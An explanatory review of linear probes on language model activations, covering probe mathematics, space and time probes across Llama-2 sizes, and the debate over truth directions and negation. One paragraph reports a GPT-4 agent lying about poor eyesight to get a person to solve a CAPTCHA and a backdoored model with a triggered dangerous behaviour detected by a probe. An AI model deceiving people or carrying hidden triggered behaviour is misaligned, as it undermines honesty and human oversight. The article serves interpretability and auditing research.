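# Linear probes for truth, space, time and world state in language models of increasing size

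## What does it mean to read a concept from a model with a linear probe?

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a neural network's internal numbers, which researchers fit to predict a fact about the text the network is processing, such as whether a sentence is true or how far north a named city lies. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the technique to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties of words from the fixed lists of numbers that software then used to represent them. Researchers have since applied it to large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and several studies report that probes score better on larger models. Whether this means larger models are easier to understand depends on what a probe measures.

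### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the numbers for "bank" can come to depend on whether "river" or "loan" stood earlier in the sentence. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the numbers of each token separately. Neither part overwrites what it receives. Both add their output to a running list that each token carries from the first layer to the last, which researchers call the residual stream. In the notation of a large survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the stream h after layer ℓ is, in essence:

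h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. In the residual stream, the length of this list is the model's hidden width.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) worked mainly with Llama-2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. A model's "scale" usually means its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters has a hidden width of 4,096, and the one with 70 billion has a hidden width of 8,192, so the tenfold larger model is only twice as wide. Most parameters are in matrices whose two sides both grow with the width, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameters in a layer, and the larger model also has more layers.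 Different model families are also trained on different amounts of text, which makes it hard to attribute a better result to size alone when comparing them.

The model is trained only to predict text, and nobody assigns meanings to the 8,192 numbers, so researchers have to find out afterwards what information is stored where. Single numbers are hard to interpret because one number often responds to several unrelated concepts, so a probe uses a weighted combination of all the numbers.

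### Making a probe

Training a linear probe starts with labelled text. Gurnee and Tegmark collected the names of 39,585 places around the world with their latitudes and longitudes, leaving out places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years. They ran every name through the model, without changing the model, and saved the residual stream at the last token of the name. For the largest Llama-2, this gives a table for each layer with one row per place and 8,192 columns.

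Next comes the fitting, on one part of the table only. For a numeric target such as latitude the usual method is ridge regression. Write x for an activation, y for the true latitude, and w·x for the sum one gets by multiplying each number in x by its own weight. The prediction is ŷ = w·x + b, and the computer picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ (y − w·x − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The sum over the training examples penalises wrong predictions, and the second term penalises large weights. Without the second term, a probe with 8,192 weights could fit chance patterns in the training places that don't hold for other places. The researcher sets λ, the strength of this penalty, by trying several values on parts of the training data.

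The remaining places serve as the test. Their score is R², the share of the variation in latitude that the probe predicts:

R² = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average latitude. Perfect predictions give 1. A probe that answers with the average for every city gets 0, and one that does worse than that goes negative.

A yes/no target, such as true or false, calls for logistic regression. The probe computes the same weighted sum and squeezes it into a probability:

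p = σ(w·x + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Fitting the probe minimises −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so confident wrong answers add heavily to the loss. Accuracy is the share of statements the probe classifies correctly, and it depends on the cut-off between "true" and "false". AUROC needs no cut-off because it is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

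### Eight invented statements

Two dimensions are enough to see the arithmetic. Suppose a model had a hidden width of 2 and produced these activations:

| Statement | Label | Activation | Score along (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (4, 3) | 11 |
| Lima is in Peru | true | (5, 3) | 13 |
| Cairo is in Egypt | true | (4, 4) | 12 |
| Bern is in Switzerland | true | (3, 2) | 8 |
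| Paris is in Peru | false | (2, 2) | 6 |
| Lima is in Egypt | false | (1, 2) | 4 |
| Cairo is in France | false | (2, 3) | 7 |
| Bern is in Austria | false | (3, 1) | 7 |

The true statements average (4, 3) and the false ones (2, 2). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives (2, 1), a candidate truth direction that points from the typical false statement to the typical true one. A statement's score is twice its first number plus its second. The two averages score 11 and 6, so a natural cut-off is halfway between them, at 8.5. A new statement, "Oslo is in Norway", has activation (4, 1) and scores 2·4 + 1·1 = 9. The probe narrowly classifies it as true, with σ(9 − 8.5) ≈ 0.62.

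The Swiss capital shows why the choice of score matters. "Bern is in Switzerland" scores 8, below the cut-off, so the probe gets one of its own eight examples wrong. Yet every true statement scores above every false one, in all 16 possible pairings, and AUROC is a perfect 1. The direction is fine and the cut-off is off; 7.5 would have served. (A real study would compute both figures on fresh statements.)

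This is a difference-in-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark (2023) call mass-mean probing in *The Geometry of Truth*. On these eight points, logistic regression without a penalty converges to the same direction, with the cut-off at 7.5, because on cleanly separable data it finds the line with the widest gap. The two methods can give different directions if the statements also vary in some other respect, such as topic, whose direction overlaps with that of truth. Logistic regression then tilts its line to avoid the interference, so its direction is no longer the one along which truth varies. Marks and Tegmark preferred the difference in means for that reason.

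There are patterns that no linear probe can classify. Let the first number now be +1 if the city is in the country and −1 if it is not, and let the second be +1 for a plain sentence and −1 for one that contains "not". The true statements "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Peru" are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The false statements "Paris is in Peru" and "Paris is not in France" are at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). A probe that scores both true statements above zero needs w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, and adding the two gives b > 0. Scoring both false statements below zero likewise requires b < 0, so no choice of weights and b can do both. The difference of the means gives no direction either, since the true statements and the false statements both average to (0, 0).

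The activation still contains enough information to tell truths from falsehoods, because the product of the two numbers is +1 for every truth and −1 for every falsehood. If a later layer computes this product and adds it to the stream as a third number, a linear probe succeeds. The model has gained no new information about Paris, but the information it already had is now in a form that a weighted sum can pick up.

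### Present, decodable, used

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's activation space, and that how far an activation lies along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a direction for furriness. An activation far along it represents the input as something very furry.

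The term "linear representation hypothesis" has become common, but its meaning is still imprecise. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 2 new papers that used it in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses has its own direction, is false. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, which takes two dimensions. The weak version holds that only some concepts are linear, and no failure can refute it because the failed concept may not be one of them. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name the model, the layer, the concept and the data. This is sensible, particularly when comparing models of different sizes, because a probe result for Llama-2-70B on one dataset doesn't establish the same result for another model.

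Even with all that pinned down, three different claims can hide behind "the model represents truth".

Reading a concept from a model can mean that the information is present in the activation, so that some procedure, however elaborate, could recover it. This is a weak claim. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting leaked test questions, notes that a flexible enough probe can recover any property that one could compute from the input text.

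Linear decodability is a stricter condition than presence, because a weighted sum must predict the concept on examples outside the probe's training data. In the invented "not" sentences, the information was present but not linearly decodable, so a failed linear probe does not show that the information is missing. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that accurate linear probes can be impossible even when a model stores its concepts as a sum of directions and a nonlinear method can recover them. The linear probes fail because the overlapping directions interfere with one another's measurement.

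The strongest of the three claims is that the model uses the information, so that its output would differ if the information did. No probe score, however high, can establish this, so researchers have to intervene on the model. They can erase the probe's direction from an activation and see whether the model's answers change. For the Oslo sentence above, erasing (2, 1) turns (4, 1) into (0.4, −0.8), which scores exactly 0. If the answers change, that is evidence of use. If they do not, Barez and colleagues caution, the model may hold the same information in a second place. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a direction to an activation, but the probe's weights are not necessarily the right direction to add. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that probe weights and steering vectors are different kinds of object, though a computer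 stores both as lists of equal length. If the first number of every activation is multiplied by ten, a steering vector's first entry has to grow tenfold to have the same effect, while the probe's first weight has to shrink tenfold.

Probes can decode information that a model doesn't use, and an early result hints that they may decode more of it as models grow. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small recurrent networks, a design older than the transformer, on artificial tasks. Their probes decoded a property well above chance even when it was random noise irrelevant to the task. When they reduced the networks' capacity, task performance held steady while probe accuracy fell. The smaller networks had kept the information the task required and dropped more of the rest. Such small networks are weak evidence about models many thousands of times larger,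 but the result suggests that probe scores could rise with size for reasons unrelated to how the model reaches its answers.

### Easier to probe, easier to read

One model is easier to probe than another if probes for a concept chosen in advance score better on it. It is easier to read if an investigator can learn more of what it represents, including things nobody thought to ask about. Belinkov lists the need to define the property beforehand as one of the method's inherent limits. A truth probe on Llama-2-70B reduces 8,192 numbers to one. A better probe makes that one number more reliable but reveals nothing more about the rest of the activation. The rest may include concepts that no human word describes. Barez and colleagues allow for networks that use such concepts consistently, and they observe that most research concentrates on concepts people already understand.

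This matters in practice to anyone who wants to check what an AI system believes or wants. Marks and Tegmark looked for ways to determine whether a model believes a given statement. They cite an agent built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have poor eyesight. People could tell it was lying from its written reasoning. A good truth probe could help when a model writes out no such reasoning. Being "easier to probe" is useful in itself here, because a probe can work as an alarm without explaining anything. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on a model with a hidden dangerous behaviour that is set off by a trigger in the input. A difference-in-means probe, built from "yes" and "no" answers to a question about doing something dangerous, identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99.

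But the people who built it knew there was a hidden behaviour to look for, whereas an auditor of a new model does not know this and may not test for the right thing. The same survey lists judging a model's safety from probe results as an inappropriate use of the method. A larger model could well do better on every probe the auditor has while its wider residual stream and additional layers hold more information that none of those probes was built to find.

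## Do larger models place cities and dates more accurately?

Ordinary text contains a lot of geographic information even when it gives no coordinates, because writers tend to mention nearby places together and describe them in similar words. In 2009, Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities using latent semantic analysis, a method that compresses a table of which words occur in which passages. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, lists several later studies that did the same with other kinds of word statistics. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, mention a study that predicted the coordinates of fictional places in Middle-earth from word co-occurrence in the *Lord of the Rings* novels.

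In 2021 Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard tried to predict city coordinates from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. According to Barenholtz, they found that these early transformers did no better than Word2Vec, which gives every word one fixed vector. They called the geographic information in the models "limited". Gurnee and Tegmark thought the models were probably just too small. The largest had 345 million parameters, about 1/200 as many as Llama-2-70B.

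### From 7 to 70 billion parameters

Besides their list of world places, Gurnee and Tegmark built lists of places in the United States and in New York City. They also built three lists of dated items: historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000; songs, films and books released since 1950; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. They fitted a probe at every layer of three Llama-2 models and of six smaller models from Pythia, an open family made for research on size and training. To limit overlap between training and test data, they put all works by one creator in the same set, and did the same with all buildings in one New York complex.

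These are the R² scores on test items for Llama-2, at a layer 60% of the way through each model:

| Dataset | Items | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
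| Headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Every score rises with every step in size. The Llama-2 models were all trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so the amount of text does not explain the trend. The Pythia models scored much lower than Llama-2, probably because they were trained on only 300 billion tokens.

The world score is already close to its maximum, so the share of variation that the probe fails to predict gives a clearer comparison. From 7B to 70B, the unpredicted share falls by a quarter for world places (from 0.119 to 0.089), by about the same proportion for historical figures, by 42% for headlines, and by 46% for songs, films and books. Size therefore helped most with recent dates, where the model has to recall many separate facts.

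Within each model, accuracy rises smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levels off. Barenholtz repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B, got nearly the same scores, and also probed the model's input vectors, before any layer has processed them. Probes on these vectors, averaged over all tokens of a place name, reached an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for both at a late layer. So the layers add something to what the separate word pieces already contain.

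Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude hardly changed the probe scores for Llama-2-70B, which suggests that the model retrieves the location even without being asked. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably. For headlines, Gurnee and Tegmark got a better score by adding a full stop and reading the activation there, perhaps because the model summarizes the sentence at that point.

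New York had the lowest scores, as expected for a list of schools, churches and housing projects. But the R² there rose from 0.219 for the 7B model to 0.359 for the 70B model, and Gurnee and Tegmark took this as a hint that large enough models could form detailed maps of single cities. The evidence for that is weak. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted locations from spelling alone, by counting the sequences of two to four characters in each name. This gave an R² of 0.61 for world places, 0.46 for US places and 0.33 for New York, where names often contain a borough or a number. The 95% interval for the New York figure is 0.29 to 0.37, so the 7B model did worse than spelling alone and the 70B model did no better. The larger model may have scored higher than the smaller one only because it preserves more of the name.

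For the other two lists of places, the improvement survives this comparison. Garg calls the score from spelling the floor, and measures how much of the distance from the floor to a perfect score a probe covers:

(R² − floor) / (1 − floor)

This share rises from 69% for the 7B model to 77% for the 70B model on world places, and from 63% to 75% on US places.

### Other model families, and unequal gains

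Godey and colleagues took almost the same list of world places, put each name into the question "Where is X in the world?" and probed a much wider range of models. These included GPT-2, OPT, GPT-Neo, Pythia and Llama-2, which predict the next token, and BERT and its relatives, which process a whole sentence at once. Within these families accuracy rose consistently with model size, and even tiny models produced recognisable maps. A simple control indicated that greater hidden width alone did not explain the improvement.

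Accuracy depended on much more than size, though. BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, did as well as a Pythia model three times its size. Multilingual models did somewhat worse than others of their size, even though their training text presumably covers more of the world.

The same study asked whether the gains reach all countries equally. It used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For N countries with average errors x₁ to x_N, the usual definition is:

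G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2N Σ xᵢ)

The sum in the numerator runs over all ordered pairs of countries. G is 0 if all errors are equal and approaches 1 if a single country accounts for nearly all the error. Godey and colleagues found that G rises with model size, both across countries and across continents, and concluded that scaling can widen gaps in geographical knowledge.

That is correct for relative gaps, but absolute gaps can narrow at the same time. Suppose a small model has errors of 10 and 20 for two countries, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.17. If a larger model has errors of 4 and 12, the gap narrows from 10 to 8, but the coefficient rises to 0.25. Similarly, the error here fell on every continent as the models grew, but it fell proportionally more in regions that were already placed more accurately.

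The training text seems to be part of the cause. Godey and colleagues counted country names in 3.5 million samples of the Pile, the text on which Pythia was trained. Errors were somewhat smaller for places in frequently named countries, except in the smallest model, where the correlation was not statistically significant. A place's population made no difference. Errors were larger in the south, but this correlation weakened as the models grew, so the north-south difference alone does not explain the rising inequality.

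### Country labels or a map?

A good score on world places does not prove that a model contains a map. Gurnee and Tegmark raise the objection themselves. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country, which says only whether a place is in that country. A probe can then learn to compute:

latitude ≈ Σ (average latitude of country c) × (1 if the place is in c, otherwise 0)

A probe that places each city at the center of its country puts Lille and Marseille at the same point in the middle of France. In this case, the model represents which country each city is in, and all the geometry is in the probe, which learned the countries' locations from its training labels.

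Barenholtz calculated that predicting the average position of each place's true country gives an R² of 0.96, higher than Llama-2-70B achieved. In principle, then, imperfect knowledge of which country each place is in could explain the model's entire score on the world map, and improvements in that knowledge could explain why larger models score higher.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with a whole block of data left out, such as one country, one US state or one decade, and then tested them on that block. If the model had only country labels, a probe that had never seen France would have no idea where to put it. They scored the result by proximity error, the share of all items that the probe places closer to the true position than it places the item in question. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The table gives the error on held-out blocks, followed in brackets by the error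 on the same blocks when the probe had seen other items from them:

| Held-out block | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.170 (0.071) | 0.156 (0.068) | 0.164 (0.071) |
| US state | 0.192 (0.144) | 0.189 (0.144) | 0.188 (0.121) |
| New York borough | 0.473 (0.331) | 0.470 (0.319) | 0.433 (0.262) |
| Century, historical figures | 0.133 (0.129) | 0.126 (0.121) | 0.119 (0.115) |
| Decade, songs, films and books | 0.158 (0.147) | 0.152 (0.141) | 0.122 (0.105) |
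| Year, headlines | 0.264 (0.258) | 0.235 (0.223) | 0.200 (0.182) |

The probes' errors on held-out countries are more than twice their ordinary errors but far smaller than chance would give, so the probes cannot be relying on country labels alone. They typically put an unseen country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They conceded that a hierarchy of labels that cross national borders, such as "Scandinavian" or "tropical", could produce the same result.

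Model size makes almost no difference to the error on held-out countries or states. For US states, the ordinary error falls in the largest model while the held-out error stays the same, as we would expect if the larger model mainly had better state labels. On the world map even the ordinary error is flat, although R² rises. This may be because the table gives every country equal weight, whereas R² gives every place equal weight and so depends mostly on countries with many entries. The list of places comes from English Wikipedia and favours the English-speaking world. If larger models improve most on well-documented countries, as the findings of Godey and colleagues suggest, R² can rise while the average over countries stays the same.

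With dates, by contrast, leaving a whole period out of the probe's training data raises its error very little, and the error on the held-out period falls steadily with model size. But the ordinary error falls at least as fast, so larger models are better at dating things in general but no better at generalizing to an unseen period. Time is also an easier case because a probe trained without headlines from 2015 is still trained on plenty from 2014 and 2016, about many of the same people and events.

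Barenholtz made the test harder by leaving whole continents out of the probe's training data. Llama-2-7B's R² fell from 0.89 to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the average. For historical figures, R² fell from 0.78 to 0.19 when a fifth of them were left out at a time, in blocks of consecutive death years. The test's design explains part of this failure. All the other continents lie east of the Americas, so a probe trained without the Americas has to extrapolate well beyond its training data, and its typical longitude error there was about 150 degrees. Still, the probe should have done better if the model had a proper internal map of the globe.

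The ordinary probe also performs poorly within countries. Barenholtz measured how well it orders places within their own country and found correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude in Llama-2-7B, and 0.20 and 0.12 in Pythia-2.8B. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that depended on the country and fitted a new probe to what remained, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53 in Llama-2 and to 0.47 and 0.49 in Pythia. Both models therefore contain a fair amount of local geography, which the ordinary probe captures poorly because distances between countries dominate its training. The difference between the models is also much smaller with the new probe, so a good part of Llama-2's apparent advantage at local ordering came from how the first probe was fitted.

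Barenholtz fitted probes to Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article a fixed vector based on the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with. For places, these vectors reached an R² of 0.79, level with Pythia-2.8B and below Llama-2-7B. For the death years of historical figures, they reached 0.80, statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B's 0.82 on the same people. The comparison unfairly favors the vectors, because each is already matched to the right person, while the language model has to identify the person from a name. But it shows that word associations, without anything like a timeline, are enough to date a historical figure about as well as a 7-billion-parameter model does.

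### One map for all kinds of things?

A latitude probe could also be adding up several unrelated directions, such as one for the latitudes of cities and another for those of lakes. Gurnee and Tegmark checked this by leaving out one kind of item at a time. In the 70B model, the error for world places rose only modestly, from 0.113 to 0.147, so cities and natural landmarks largely share the same directions. The error for historical figures did not rise.

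Probes on larger models are sometimes more accurate on kinds of item they have not seen. On US places, the error fell from 0.262 in the 7B model to 0.203 in the 70B model. The exception is the list of songs, films and books, where the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The dates were still mostly in the right order, but songs, films and books have different typical release dates, and the probe seems to have shifted an entire category too early or too late.

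### Does the model use the information?

Gurnee and Tegmark looked in single neurons for evidence that the models use this information. A neuron is one unit of an MLP. It computes a number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed direction by that number, and adds the result back to the stream. They searched for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's and found several that respond to where or when something is, across all the kinds of items in their lists. These neurons formed during training on text alone, without coordinates as labels.

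The activation of one neuron in the 19th layer of Llama-2-7B has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The researchers gave the model a famous title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would reveal the decade. They then fixed the neuron's activation at a series of values, which was enough to change the model's answer for the song, film and book they tested.

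They also set neurons to zero while running the model on Wikipedia text. Without one of the space neurons, the model was much worse at predicting "Europe" after "one of the tallest active volcanoes in" in a sentence about Mount Etna. The loss rose by 1.97, so the probability of the right word fell to about a seventh of its previous value. Removing another space neuron most affected predictions of climate zone codes. Gurnee and Tegmark list only the ten passages where the loss rose most for each neuron, so the typical effect may be far smaller.

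Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, intervened on the whole activation instead of one neuron. They asked GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, to name the country of a city. At the 12th layer, they changed the city's activation in small steps, in the direction that made the probe's prediction of its coordinates more accurate. This raised the model's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while steps in the opposite direction lowered it to nearly zero.

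Chen and colleagues suspect that the model was already performing close to its limit, so better coordinates could not help it much. Another possible explanation is that an activation can move away from the correct location without limit, and after 80 steps it may be unlike anything the model encountered in training, which would make almost any answer worse. Moving a city to a chosen place is a more specific test. In a related experiment, they pushed Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires and used a separate classifier to read the country from the model's last layer. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and its neighbours fell, but not by enough to change the final answer.

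Together, these experiments make it likely that models use some of the information the probes detect. They don't show that larger models use it more, because the neuron experiments involved only the smallest Llama-2 model and the others involved even smaller models.

### Mesh points or waves

If a model does have a map, Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that it uses a hierarchical mesh, a set of reference points at several levels of detail, rather than latitude and longitude. The model would describe a place as a mixture of the nearest points at each level, perhaps a continent, a country and a city, and a probe would learn to convert the mixture into degrees. They expect larger models to have more points and finer levels, down to neighbourhoods. Scores for US places improved more than those for the whole world, which fits this conjecture. The New York scores would be the natural test, but spelling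 alone accounts for them.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive a different structure from the statistics of text. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur close together. Their assumption is that, for words which name points in time or space, only the distance between the points matters:

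Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ Pⱼ C(distance between i and j)

April and May should occur together about as often as October and November, after adjusting for how common each word is, because both pairs are one month apart. Karkada and colleagues prove that when co-occurrence depends only on the time between dates, simple word vectors trained on the text consist of sine and cosine waves. In the vectors for years, the slowest wave separates early years from late ones, and faster waves separate years that are close together. A linear probe can add up the waves to approximate the year, and each wave it includes makes it more precise. The predicted curves closely match word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models.

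The months still formed a circle after the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned two months together, because many other words vary with the seasons and link each month to its neighbours.

In the mesh account, each point is relevant only to its own surroundings, whereas in the wave account, each wave extends over the entire map or timeline. Waves might also explain why probes fail on unseen continents, because a sum of waves can approximate a straight line over one range and depart from it by any amount outside that range.

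### Newer models

More recent work mostly studies questions other than the effect of model size. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports that linear probes recover the coordinates of places a model has learned about from descriptions of their local surroundings, though non-linear probes are more accurate. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes can decode location from models trained on images with text, and do so much better than from models trained on images alone. This supports the idea that much of the geographic information comes from language.

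Current open models did poorly when tested at the scale of a city. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B coordinates in Los Angeles and London, asked them to describe each location, and compared the answers with Airbnb hosts' descriptions. gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B scored below a baseline that picks a random host's description from the training data, and Gemma scored only slightly above it. A model can fail this test just by not writing like an Airbnb host. The test also goes from coordinates to words, the reverse of a probe, so the models' activations could still contain a better map than their answers suggest.

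The more direct follow-up would repeat the hardest held-out tests on larger models. Barenholtz tested models only up to Llama-2-7B and allows that probes on much larger models may order places better within countries, or do better on a continent left out of their training data. Gurnee and Tegmark's results for held-out countries stayed flat from 7 to 70 billion parameters, which is a reason to doubt that size alone will bring these improvements.

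## Do larger models separate true statements from false ones more cleanly?

A city's location is the same in every sentence that names it, but a statement's truth depends on the whole sentence, and adding "not" reverses it. Negated statements led to a dispute in 2023 over whether probes had found truth in language models or only something that usually correlates with it.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reasoned that a model needs some notion of truth to predict text. For example, a text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" may well go on to call this a misconception, while one that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to the other planets. They compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities, companies and chemical elements. For most topics, they made the false sentences by taking a value from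 another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a small neural network to classify the sentences from a model's activations, using five topics for training and the sixth for testing. This kind of classifier can pick up more complicated patterns than a linear probe can.

Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B, which Meta released in 2022, and 83% for Llama-2-7B, a difference of 12 percentage points between models of almost the same size. Azaria and Mitchell also showed OPT-6.7B a few labelled examples and asked it whether each sentence was true. Its answers were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, so the model's activations contained information about truth that was missing from its answers.

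In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the classifier on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters, about five times as many as the original model had. The classifier again did well on topics outside its training data, with an accuracy of 81% to 83% on scientific facts and 72% to 77% on companies, depending on the layer. When they negated the sentences, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy dropped to between 37% and 41% on facts and between 43% and 56% on companies.

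A classifier that had learned nothing would score about 50%. A score of 37% means it had learned a fairly consistent signal that tends to give the wrong answer when a sentence contains "not". Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in general. Adding negated sentences from another topic to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–63%. In one version of this test, though, the training data contained 550 negated sentences and about 16,000 affirmative ones, so a classifier could ignore "not" and still get nearly all the training examples right.

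### Statements that are true but improbable

Marks and Tegmark (2023, revised 2024) took up the dispute with simpler sentences. Their main datasets each use one template: "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'", and comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They added negations of the first two, "smaller than" versions of the comparisons, and pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or". They chose statements that the models would almost certainly understand, so that a probe would not fail just because the model lacked a fact.

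They also tried to remove clues that a probe could use instead of truth. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. In the "and" sentences, each half was independently true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so the whole sentence was true half the time.

The most obvious rival explanation was that probes detect how plausible a statement is, not whether it is true. A model trained to predict text has to track how probable a sentence is, and true sentences tend to be more probable than false ones. Truth correlated with the log probability that Llama-2-70B assigned to the sentence at 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and 0.95 for those about Spanish words. For negated statements, the correlations were negative (−0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish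 words). For example, the model assigns France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. A probe that measured only probability would therefore do worse than chance on negated statements.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether truth probes simply detect probable text. They used 10,000 pieces of text that made no factual claims, each ending in either the most probable or the 100th most probable next token according to a LLaMA model. Probes trained to distinguish the two endings classified statements as true or false well on Spanish translations, where truth and probability go together, but did worse than chance on datasets where they conflict. The models must therefore linearly represent something that tracks truth and is not just probability. It could still be what people commonly believe, because the statements tested were too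 uncontroversial to distinguish common belief from truth.

### From surface features to a common direction

Before fitting any probes, Marks and Tegmark looked for where the model represents whether a statement is true. They gave Llama-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and prompted it to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". Then they replaced one activation at a time with the matching one from a run with Toronto instead of Chicago. Replacements strongly affected the answer in three places: the city name, the end of the statement including its full stop, and the last token before the answer. They read the activations at the end of the statement because it is the natural place for a summary of the whole sentence.

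They plotted these activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Because PCA uses no labels, true and false statements separate in the plot only if truth is one of the largest differences between the activations.

In Llama-2-7B, the "larger than" and "smaller than" statements clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" occurred. In Llama-2-13B, true statements separated from false ones within each dataset, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In Llama-2-70B, they separated in the same direction in both datasets.

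The 13B model could produce this pattern without representing truth. Suppose its most prominent feature is whether the first number is the larger one. True "larger than" statements have this feature and false ones lack it, and the reverse holds for "smaller than" statements. The two datasets would then separate in opposite directions, as they did. In the 70B model, the most prominent feature is one that both kinds of true statement share.

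A similar change takes place across the layers of the 13B model. In early layers, the direction that separates true from false city statements is opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions then become perpendicular, and finally nearly the same. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models develop more abstract features in later layers and at larger scale.

The plots are suggestive, but they show only which features are prominent. The 7B model might have a truth direction that accounts for too little of the variation to appear among the top two components. A probe trained with labels could still find it.

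### A direction that flips with "not"

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated sentences with two directions instead of one. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for one with "not". They approximate the activation x of a statement as

x ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and form. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

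For city statements, the product τ·p is +1 if the city is in the named country and −1 if it is not, whether or not the statement contains "not". Marks and Tegmark had proposed much the same feature, which they called "close association".

The formula also predicts when a probe will fail. A difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative statements finds the direction t_G + t_P, whereas negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. Whether the probe carries over depends on the sign of

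(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones, which would explain Levinstein and Herrmann's 37%. If the lengths are equal, the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements are perpendicular, and the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_G is longer, the probe ranks them correctly. These cases match the sequence of opposite, perpendicular and aligned directions that Marks and Tegmark saw across the layers of the 13B model. The change from 13B to 70B would also fit this explanation if scale strengthens general truth relative to simpler features.

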